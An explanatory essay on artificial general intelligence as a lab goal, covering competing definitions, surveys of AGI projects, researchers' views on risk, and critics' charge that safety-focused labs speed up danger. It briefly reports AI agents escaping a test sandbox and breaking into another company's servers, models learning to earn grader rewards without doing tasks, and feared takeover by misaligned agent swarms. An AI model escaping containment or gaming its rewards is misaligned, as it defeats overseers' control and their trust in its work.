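# Artificial general intelligence as a goal of AI labs, and the danger the labs themselves are said to pose

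## What AGI is, who is trying to build it, and the charge against the builders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* lists OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude) among the companies whose stated goal is to build it. Many people at these companies think AGI could be catastrophic. A mid-2025 article in Mint called it "peculiar" that inventors so worried about an invention would keep working on it. Critics charge that the builders, including those who set out to make AI safe, add to the danger by bringing AGI closer and by pushing rivals to hurry.

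### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the companies now trying to build it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that he was writing about international security. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 and suggested it for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. The early enthusiasts worked on the fringe of the field. Large companies have since taken up the goal, and each has its own idea of what would count as reaching it.

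OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers, because it does not act on its own. Abilities that nobody pays for do not count either. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects, in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that wages, regulation and institutions determine what is economically valuable. If so, whether a system meets the definition could change even if the system did not. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans this means and what the systems must be smarter at.

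For some years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. A 2023 version of the agreement reportedly set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any announcement of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technological progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. By September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

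Google DeepMind measures AI against the human mind rather than the labour market. Its 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes in detail, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. The levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman, and autonomy is graded separately. The framework treats AGI as a range of capability with no single threshold.

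Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to compare an AI system's cognitive abilities with people's. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system a wide range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and work out what share of those people the system beats. The resulting profile would show where the system is weak. A system that beat nearly everyone at reasoning but fell below the median at memory, for example, would probably fail at some ordinary work. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition do not yet exist.

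*A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal from outside the labs, scores AI models against a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both were very poor at storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are better evidence of how fast AI is changing than of how capable it is now.

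In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer and to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a much higher standard than the one in OpenAI's charter, because a system could outperform ordinary workers at most paid jobs and still be far from matching a Nobel laureate in biology.

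Definitions of AGI differ so much that people disagree about whether it has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. A few weeks later Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, tried a newer Anthropic model and judged it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He was comparing it with most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which leaves out a lot of human work. Some of this disagreement is about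 what the machines can do, but a good deal of it is about what "AGI" means, so a date for AGI is of little use without a definition.

Superintelligence, unlike AGI, means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might build a more capable successor, which would do the same in turn. The field calls this recursive self-improvement, and many of the worst scenarios involve it, with AGI as an early step and superintelligence as the result.

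### Who is building it

People in the field call any university or company group that builds AI systems a lab. Surveys have found dozens of AGI projects, which fall into four main kinds.

- University groups are mostly small. At Temple University in Philadelphia, Pei Wang has spent decades on NARS, a general-purpose reasoning system that has to cope with too little knowledge and too little time.
- Non-profits include the SingularityNET Foundation, where Goertzel now works and which supports an open-source AGI project, OpenCog Hyperon.
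- State-backed institutes include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2020 and has the support of the Chinese authorities.
- Company labs include Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The line between non-profit and commercial labs is not always clear. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.

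The four kinds have very unequal amounts of money. Mint reported in 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was building a data centre the size of Manhattan that would use as much energy in a year as New Zealand. No university can afford to build on that scale. A professor might still hasten AGI through an idea that companies take up, but the charge is mainly against the frontier labs, the developers whose systems are among the most capable, and nearly all of these are companies.

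### How a frontier model is made

Production begins with pre-training, the most expensive stage. The model works through an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly predicting the next word. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A writer in Mint compares this to pouring all the information ever digitised into a bucket made of a billion dollars' worth of chips. The model takes no actions in the world at this stage, but critics see an indirect danger in each bigger run, because it raises the limit on what the finished system can do and, if it succeeds, shows rivals that the spending pays off.

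Later training, called post-training, turns the raw predictor into a usable system. People show the model examples of good answers and rate its attempts. Engineers also give it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic grader rewards success. Developers do much of their work on alignment at this stage, which means making the system pursue what they or its users intend. However, the model may learn to earn the grader's reward without doing the task.

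Testing comes next. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* explains two of the usual tools: a red team, whose members attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a model from doing harm outside it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, got out of a sandbox during a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

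A lab's staff often use a model before its public release to write code and run experiments for the next one. Recursive self-improvement would take hold during this internal use, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. A model can therefore speed up the whole field before anyone outside the lab has seen it.

The last stage is release, which lets strangers use the model for their own purposes. A customer may trick it into helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the model is closed, the lab keeps the weights and can cut the customer off. But anyone can copy the weights of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot recall the copies. Release also shows rivals what performance they have to beat.

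In practice the stages overlap, because labs test half-trained models and keep training models that their staff already use. But release still comes after testing and internal use, so if a lab promises only not to release dangerous models, its promise doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing or one that is already helping to design its successor.

### The charge in four premises

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, accused the AI labs of "gambling with our lives", the Cyprus Mail reported. The charge can be set out as an argument against any particular lab, with four premises.

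1. AGI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The lab's work brings AGI closer or makes rivals hurry.
3. Others would not have done that work as soon.
4. The lab's safety gains do not make up for it.

The charge needs all four, and it can hold against one lab and fail against another.

Premise 1 has supporters inside the labs. Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and severe economic disruption as dangers. He wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Some people reject the premise because they expect AI to stall well short of such powers, or because they think people will keep control of whatever they build. Others, including President Donald Trump, regard the alarm itself as the threat. Trump has called it a "hoax" and says a slowdown would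 only benefit China.

Under premise 2, a lab can cause harm in two ways. It may advance the technology itself, or it may frighten competitors into moving faster, in a race where each developer sacrifices safety for speed because another may get there first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears that this pressure could outrun the safeguards even at companies with sincere public commitments to safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race even though its chief executive, Amodei, warns of a race to the bottom. Amodei partly concedes the charge, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

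This premise depends on the assumption that AGI is more dangerous the sooner it comes. The usual reason given is that alignment research needs time. Amodei agrees with his critics on this too, and thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

Premise 3 is about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Anna opens a café in a village that has none, and Ben would have opened one two months later. Even if Anna runs hers for twenty years, her counterfactual effect on the village's supply is only two months of coffee. The effect is larger if Ben hears of her plans and opens earlier than he would have without her. Similarly, a lab that trains a powerful model in March, when a rival would have had an equal one in May, has brought that model forward by two months, and its effect also includes any speeding up it caused at other labs. This premise is hard to test because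 nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab.

Premise 4 requires weighing the time lost against benefits of a different kind: safety methods that rivals copy, better practices across the industry, and perhaps a more careful developer in the lead at a critical time. Amodei claims of Anthropic that a company run this way can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. This claim is counterfactual, like the critics' own, and just as hard to check. The labs reply to the charge as a whole that others will build AGI whether or not they do, and that careful developers do more good at the frontier. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

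## Surveys of AGI projects and of what their researchers say about danger

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 across 37 countries. The two lists show who was trying to build AGI before the present boom, what they said they wanted it for, and whether they said anything about the danger.

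### How GCRI counted

Baum worked only from public material. According to GCRI, he used 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and extensive web searches. For the second survey, the team added newer journal issues and proceedings, suggestions from readers, and searches of Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (a code-sharing site). The team counted a project as active if it had produced anything public in the previous three years.

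The researchers then recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, engagement with safety, and any military connections, as well as whether it published its code.

Most of the rise from 45 projects to 72 comes from the better search. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 list, 24 were already active in 2017, but Baum had missed them. With those added, Fitzgerald and colleagues put the 2017 total at 70. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had become inactive and 15 others had started, a net gain of two in three years. The table gives Fitzgerald and colleagues' figures, with the same coding rules applied to all three columns. A project can appear under more than one type of institution or goal, and the table leaves out a few rare goals, such as animal welfare.

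| | 2017, first count | 2017, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Listed companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government bodies | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Goal: benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Goal: advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
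| Goal: profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledges safety issues | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismisses safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The United States had 32 of the projects in 2020, China had five and Britain had four. Nine had military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and the team found no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage.

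### Scholars and companies

In 2017, Baum identified two clusters of AGI projects. Academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge and were mostly inactive on safety, while corporate projects tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity and were more often active on safety. In 2020, GCRI found both clusters again and added a third, made up of small private companies with varied goals and no activity on safety.

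Twelve of the 15 academic projects in 2020 gave knowledge as a goal, while 26 of the 45 corporate ones promised to benefit humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues think this difference in goals matters for risk, because someone who pursues AGI as an intellectual feat is more likely to see building it as worthwhile in itself and to pay little attention to the consequences.

Corporate and academic projects differ less on safety than the clusters suggest. Of the purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) at least acknowledged safety issues, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) purely academic ones. With so few academic projects, reclassifying one changes their share by about eight percentage points. Reclassifications do happen. For example, the team moved Leabra, a brain-modelling project, from "unspecified" to "active" after finding a paper that the first survey had overlooked. Projects differ more by stated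 goal. Eleven of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals (55%) engaged with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual ones (36%).

The threshold for counting as active on safety was also low. Cyc, a Texas company that has been building a database of common-sense knowledge since 1984, qualified because a partner company's website said that experts could review the system's reasoning. Cognitive Science & Solutions qualified by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro qualified by promising systems that would be almost incapable of turning unfriendly, though its founder dismissed the doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. These projects got the same label as DeepMind and OpenAI, which were doing safety research together.

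Stated goals may mislead even more. The team recorded only what a project explicitly said about itself. Only three of the 72 projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The team classified OpenAI as humanitarian based on its own website, a year after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that some developers may be pretending to be responsible while recklessly pursuing their own interests, so a lab's statement that it exists to benefit humanity is weak evidence in its defence. A group may also work on safety without mentioning it in public, which makes a professor's silence weak evidence of neglect.

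### What the counts miss

Both totals are lower bounds. The researchers searched mainly in English and could not see secret work. Six of the projects they traced back to 2017 were not publicly visible that year, and they suspected that a similar number were hidden in 2020. The list omits the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020.

Thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The three-year rule kept Uber's AI laboratory on the list although the company had just closed it. Only four projects counted as large, with around 50 people or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two brain-simulation projects based in Lausanne, Switzerland, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A low total therefore does not mean that the surveys understate the number of serious contenders.

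The most serious gap is in the coverage of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies all of today's frontier models. The researchers left out groups that did only deep learning unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually and experts disagreed about whether the technique could lead to AGI. They excluded Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, because they considered it mainly a narrow-AI group. They acknowledged that the picture would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. Much of the list therefore describes routes to AGI that the frontier labs did not take.

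This limits how well the surveys can test the charge against the labs. They record what builders declared, but the team's only measure of capability was size, which it called an imperfect proxy. A long list of projects does not show that any of them brought AGI closer.

### Artificial brains and cognitive architectures

Hugo de Garis continued trying to build artificial brains even though he expected a catastrophe. He ran the Brain Builder Group at ATR Labs in Kyoto in the late 1990s and later moved to Xiamen University in China, where he led a four-year project, begun in 2008, to build the country's first artificial brain. *The China Brain Project and the future of industry* (2009) reports that the project had 20 people and a budget of 10.5 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million at the time.

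*The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010) describes a method called "evolutionary engineering". A program generates many variants of a small neural network, keeps the ones that do a simple task best, varies those and repeats. A desktop supercomputer could evolve one module this way in seconds. Human "brain architects" would then connect tens of thousands of modules according to their own designs. The idea came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought of a mind as a society of simple agents. The laboratory seems to have closed around 2010, when de Garis left Xiamen. The Chinese Academy of Sciences later gave the same name to a separate project, which is on GCRI's list.

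De Garis used the word "artilects", short for artificial intellects, for machines he thought could surpass the human brain trillions of trillions of times over. He wrote before 2000 that the great political issue of the coming century would be whether to build godlike brains that "one day may decide to exterminate us". In *The Artilect War*, he predicts a bitter struggle between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he admits that the long term terrifies him and keeps him awake at night. He expected a war that would kill billions and saw no way to avoid it, because the economic and military pressure to build artilects would be enormous. By GCRI's account, he nonetheless suggested that a world of artilects might be worth creating even if it meant eliminating humanity.

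That is the most extreme form of the charge's first premise, and it came from a man who was trying to build artilects. His belief that they were probably inevitable is also an early version of the labs' reply that others would build AGI anyway. His work is a much weaker example of a lab adding to the danger, because it involved 20 people evolving small modules, an approach that did not lead to today's frontier models.

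Other academics worked on cognitive architectures, computer models of the overall structure of a mind, with parts for functions such as memory, perception and reasoning. Soar, which John Laird leads at the University of Michigan, dates from 1981. Its name comes from "state, operator, apply, result". The program looks at its situation, picks an action, applies it and gets a new situation. A spin-off company sells to the American armed forces. The GCRI team found no position on AGI safety from the project.

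Paul Rosenbloom helped lead Soar before building Sigma at the University of Southern California, where he sought a single compact design for virtual humans and robots. In a 2013 interview he questioned whether superhuman general intelligence was possible, but said he had no particular expertise on the matter. He also accepted that taking "the ethical high ground" might mean that humans are "eventually superseded". GCRI coded Sigma as "unspecified" on safety, which does not adequately reflect these views.

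Leaders of other projects were blunter.

- Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta models the human neocortex, saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence.
- Eray Özkural, who leads a small Turkish project called Omega, called the idea of AGI risk "comical".
- The Australian group Cerenaut thought that talk of runaway machines distracted people from the harm that AI was already doing.
- Ilya Shishkin, a Russian developer working alone, called AI "certainly unsafe" and said the only hope was that it would take pity on us.

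### What researchers answered when asked

GCRI gathered statements that people had already published. Between 2010 and 2012, several AGI researchers answered questions about the danger, most of which came from people in or around the Singularity Institute. This Californian non-profit, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals could wipe out humanity.

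Ben Goertzel, whose open-source AGI project and work with de Garis made him a leading figure in the field, replied to the institute in October 2010 with a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The scary idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a special theory of how to make it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI was risky and that its ethics mattered a great deal. But the institute's case relied on the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and he pointed out that developers design and teach a mind rather than pick one at random. He also complained that nobody had set out the full argument rigorously. He thought people would learn how to make AGI ethical by building early, limited systems and studying them. OpenAI now makes much the same case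 for doing safety work on its most capable models.

The blogger Alexander Kruel sent researchers a standard set of questions about when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to destroy humanity. Shane Legg, who was then starting DeepMind with others to build AGI, answered in 2011. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after that, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

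In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, published an exchange with Pei Wang, who created the NARS reasoning system. Wang based his objection on NARS, which learns from experience and whose goals change as it learns. He argued that if all intelligence works this way, a friendly AI will be mainly the product of a good education, and no designer can guarantee its safety in advance, just as parents cannot guarantee that a baby will never become a criminal. Muehlhauser's side wanted such a guarantee because a superintelligence that turned out badly might leave nobody to correct the mistake. In 2011 Wang had suggested that NARS might reach human level by 2021, which it did not.

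Goertzel and Wang thought that people could bring up an AGI to behave well with ordinary care, but the institute thought that a small error could be fatal. Working on AGI is how people learn to make it safe if Goertzel was right, but it uses up the time they need if the institute was right. The interviews cannot settle this because they record the opinions of a few people who chose to answer, many with careers in the field. A 2011 study by Baum and others also found AGI experts divided over whether companies, open-source communities or the American military would be the better developers.

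### Who wants to build it now

GCRI has not published a third survey to update the figure of 72, judging by its *Artificial Intelligence* page, which runs to about 2024. In 2020 its team searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies (Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter) and found none. But Amazon opened an "AGI lab" in San Francisco in December 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal. Twitter, renamed X, became part of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in March 2025.

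OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are therefore far from alone. Others that have publicly made AGI or superintelligence their aim include:

- Meta, which put its AI work under a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025
- Microsoft, which set up a superintelligence team of its own later that year
- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded in 2024 with superintelligence as its only product
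- xAI, whose aim Musk described in 2023 as building a "good AGI"
- DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as its goal
- the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, the clearest state-backed case

These are only declarations, and some may be aimed at investors and recruits. In 2020, GCRI found 39 groups that used words like "AGI" and "superintelligence" but showed little sign of working on either, and it suspected that some wanted attention. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, however, have the money to try to build AGI.

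Universities mostly don't host AGI projects on the scale of the largest companies' projects. In 2020 they could still host something the size of OpenAI: the Human Brain Project had been promised about $1 billion over ten years, as much as investors had pledged to OpenAI at its founding. That project ended in 2023, and companies now spend many times that sum on a single data centre. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of the previous year's notable AI models, though universities still led in highly cited research. Fitzgerald and colleagues attributed the fall in academic projects mainly to professors who left for other AI work. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, an influential mathematical theory of general intelligence, was already on leave at DeepMind.

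In 2017 Baum worried that academics building AGI were paying little attention to safety, and that companies building it might put profit ahead of safety and the public interest. By 2020 Baum's team had become more concerned about the companies because the number of corporate projects had grown. Frontier work has since shifted from universities to industry, which gives that concern more weight.

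## The argument that careful labs add to the danger, and the labs' defence

Some companies at the frontier of AI say they are there to make it safe. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling its work on powerful AI a "calculated bet", given that others may build it anyway. Critics think a lab like this can raise the risk its founders wanted to lower. It could speed up the technology, provoke rivals, spread ideas and trained people, make building AGI look respectable, or gather too much power in one company.

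### Differential technological development

Both sides rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered it as an alternative to slowing all technology. Technology can lower risk as well as raise it, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous kinds and speeding up the protective ones. He thought that a ban on a profitable technology would probably fail, but that people could still affect the speed and order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes his 2019 version, which favours technologies that reduce the dangers posed by nature or by other technologies. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, applies the principle to biotechnology as well as AI.

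Someone has to learn how to control a very capable system before anyone builds one, so a lab that brings AGI forward by a year helps only if it brings the necessary safety methods forward by more than a year. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that one of its key goals is to "differentially accelerate" safety work. Its critics accept this test but think the company fails it. The test is hard to apply because the same work can advance both safety and capability. For example, researchers still argue over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, did more for safety or for capability.

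### Speeding up the technology

Remmelt Ellen argues in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) that these researchers directly sped up AI development. Ellen has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. His main example comes from before Anthropic existed, when Dario Amodei and several of its other founders worked at OpenAI. Citing a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen writes that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once. A few dozen chips then counted as large-scale, and some of Amodei's colleagues wanted to go more gradually.

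Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He admits that his essay is not a balanced analysis, but he gives evidence that nobody else was about to do the same. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses. Its head of research proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

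The labs' usual answer is that AGI is coming anyway. This could mean that AGI will arrive eventually, or that it will arrive just as soon without the lab. Only the second claim answers the charge, which is that the labs make AGI arrive sooner. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040.

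The labs' defence is more convincing now than it was in 2020. So many rich companies have since declared AGI or superintelligence their goal that the work would go on if any one of them closed. But it does not excuse a lab that pulls ahead of the others and shows them what is possible.

Scott Alexander defended cooperation with the labs on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, before ChatGPT appeared. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most harm the ones that respond to shaming, and would let companies that cared less about safety take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he conceded that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, in which case thirty more years of alignment research could matter more than which company built it first.

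Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shows that whether joining a race reduces the danger depends on what rivals would do. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Joining the race therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is racing anyway, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have held back. Carlsmith also warns that the belief that others will race can be self-fulfilling. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, makes a similar criticism of Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complaining that Amodei sets out the dangers, then commits himself to racing and rules out doing much about it because others will go ahead regardless.

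Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. Sam Bowman of Anthropic writes in *The Checklist* that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Amodei adds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

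This shows that safety researchers need access to the best models, but not that their employer has to build them. Anthropic's own account also has a difficulty. The company accepts that alignment may be easy, hard but possible, or impossible, and warns that the impossible case may look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. If so, researchers would need to build a dangerous system to find out that it was dangerous.

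Some people at OpenAI thought that going slowly was risky too, because it could create a "hardware overhang". If AI research stops while chip factories keep running, whoever resumes it can use all the accumulated computing power at once, and AI may then improve faster than society can adapt. Ellen quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, as saying that the effect seemed real in hindsight. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra work safety researchers would have done if progress had been slower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument for reaching AGI early and gradually.

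Ellen replies that AI companies' demand for chips leads factories to make more. Microsoft built extra data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production. When chips ran short, Altman asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in making more, even though this would add to the surplus he was worried about. Ellen's reply is strongest for the specialised chips that AI companies order. General progress in chipmaking would continue without those orders, so a long halt could still end in a jump in AI capabilities. Carlsmith counts overhangs among the ways that restraint could backfire, but he still wants governments and companies to gain the ability to slow down.

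### Provoking rivals

The founders of OpenAI worried about the dangers of AI, but Alexander thinks they probably started a race with DeepMind by setting up a second lab. A lab can also start a race by succeeding. In Hao's account, as Ellen quotes it, ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its two main AI groups, Mark Zuckerberg to commit Meta's full resources, and Chinese investors to begin funding enormous models. They had all seen that there was money to be made, and they didn't need to copy OpenAI's methods in detail.

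Amodei answers that competition can also push companies to be more careful, in what he calls a race to the top. He means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to get other companies to adopt them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

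This is a plausible way for good practice to spread, since AI companies compete fiercely for staff. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he identifies the practice only as "X", so outsiders can't check how often this happens or how much changes as a result. They can check the case of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having them, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

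Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, which encourages its rivals to run both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei himself accepts that a lab in second place can still lead by example, though with less force. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

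The race to the top would therefore be a better defence for a lab that stayed slightly behind the leaders, because it would speed up the field less. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

### Spreading ideas and trained people

In January 2020 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Anyone who read the paper could estimate how much a bigger budget would improve a model. Ellen asks why people who wanted gradual progress would publish this. A few months later the GPT-3 paper gave competitors a working example.

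Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for bigger language models. DeepMind put more resources into such models after GPT-3 came out. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Ellen argues that a safety researcher who studies a model's dangerous abilities may also inspire colleagues to build new ones.

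Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It does publish safety research, which it wants other labs to copy. This policy is differential technological development in practice, and a reasonable answer to Ellen's complaint about papers. But it does little about staff who leave, or about products that show rivals what to try to build.

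### Making the enterprise look acceptable

Ellen also accuses the labs of "safety-washing". He argues that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a lab to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. He blames the labs' supporters as well, in particular 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. Its job board described posts at AI labs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, though some, such as IT support and product engineering, had little to do with safety. After Ellen complained, 80,000 Hours took one job down and kept most of the others.

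Benjamin, who replied for 80,000 Hours, said that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. A commenter on Ellen's essay argued that if a worried engineer turns down a lab job, someone less worried will take it, the safety-washing will continue, and the lab will have one fewer person saying that its work could kill everyone. The commenter thought this warning might carry more weight from an ordinary engineer than from someone on the safety team, whose job is to worry about such risks.

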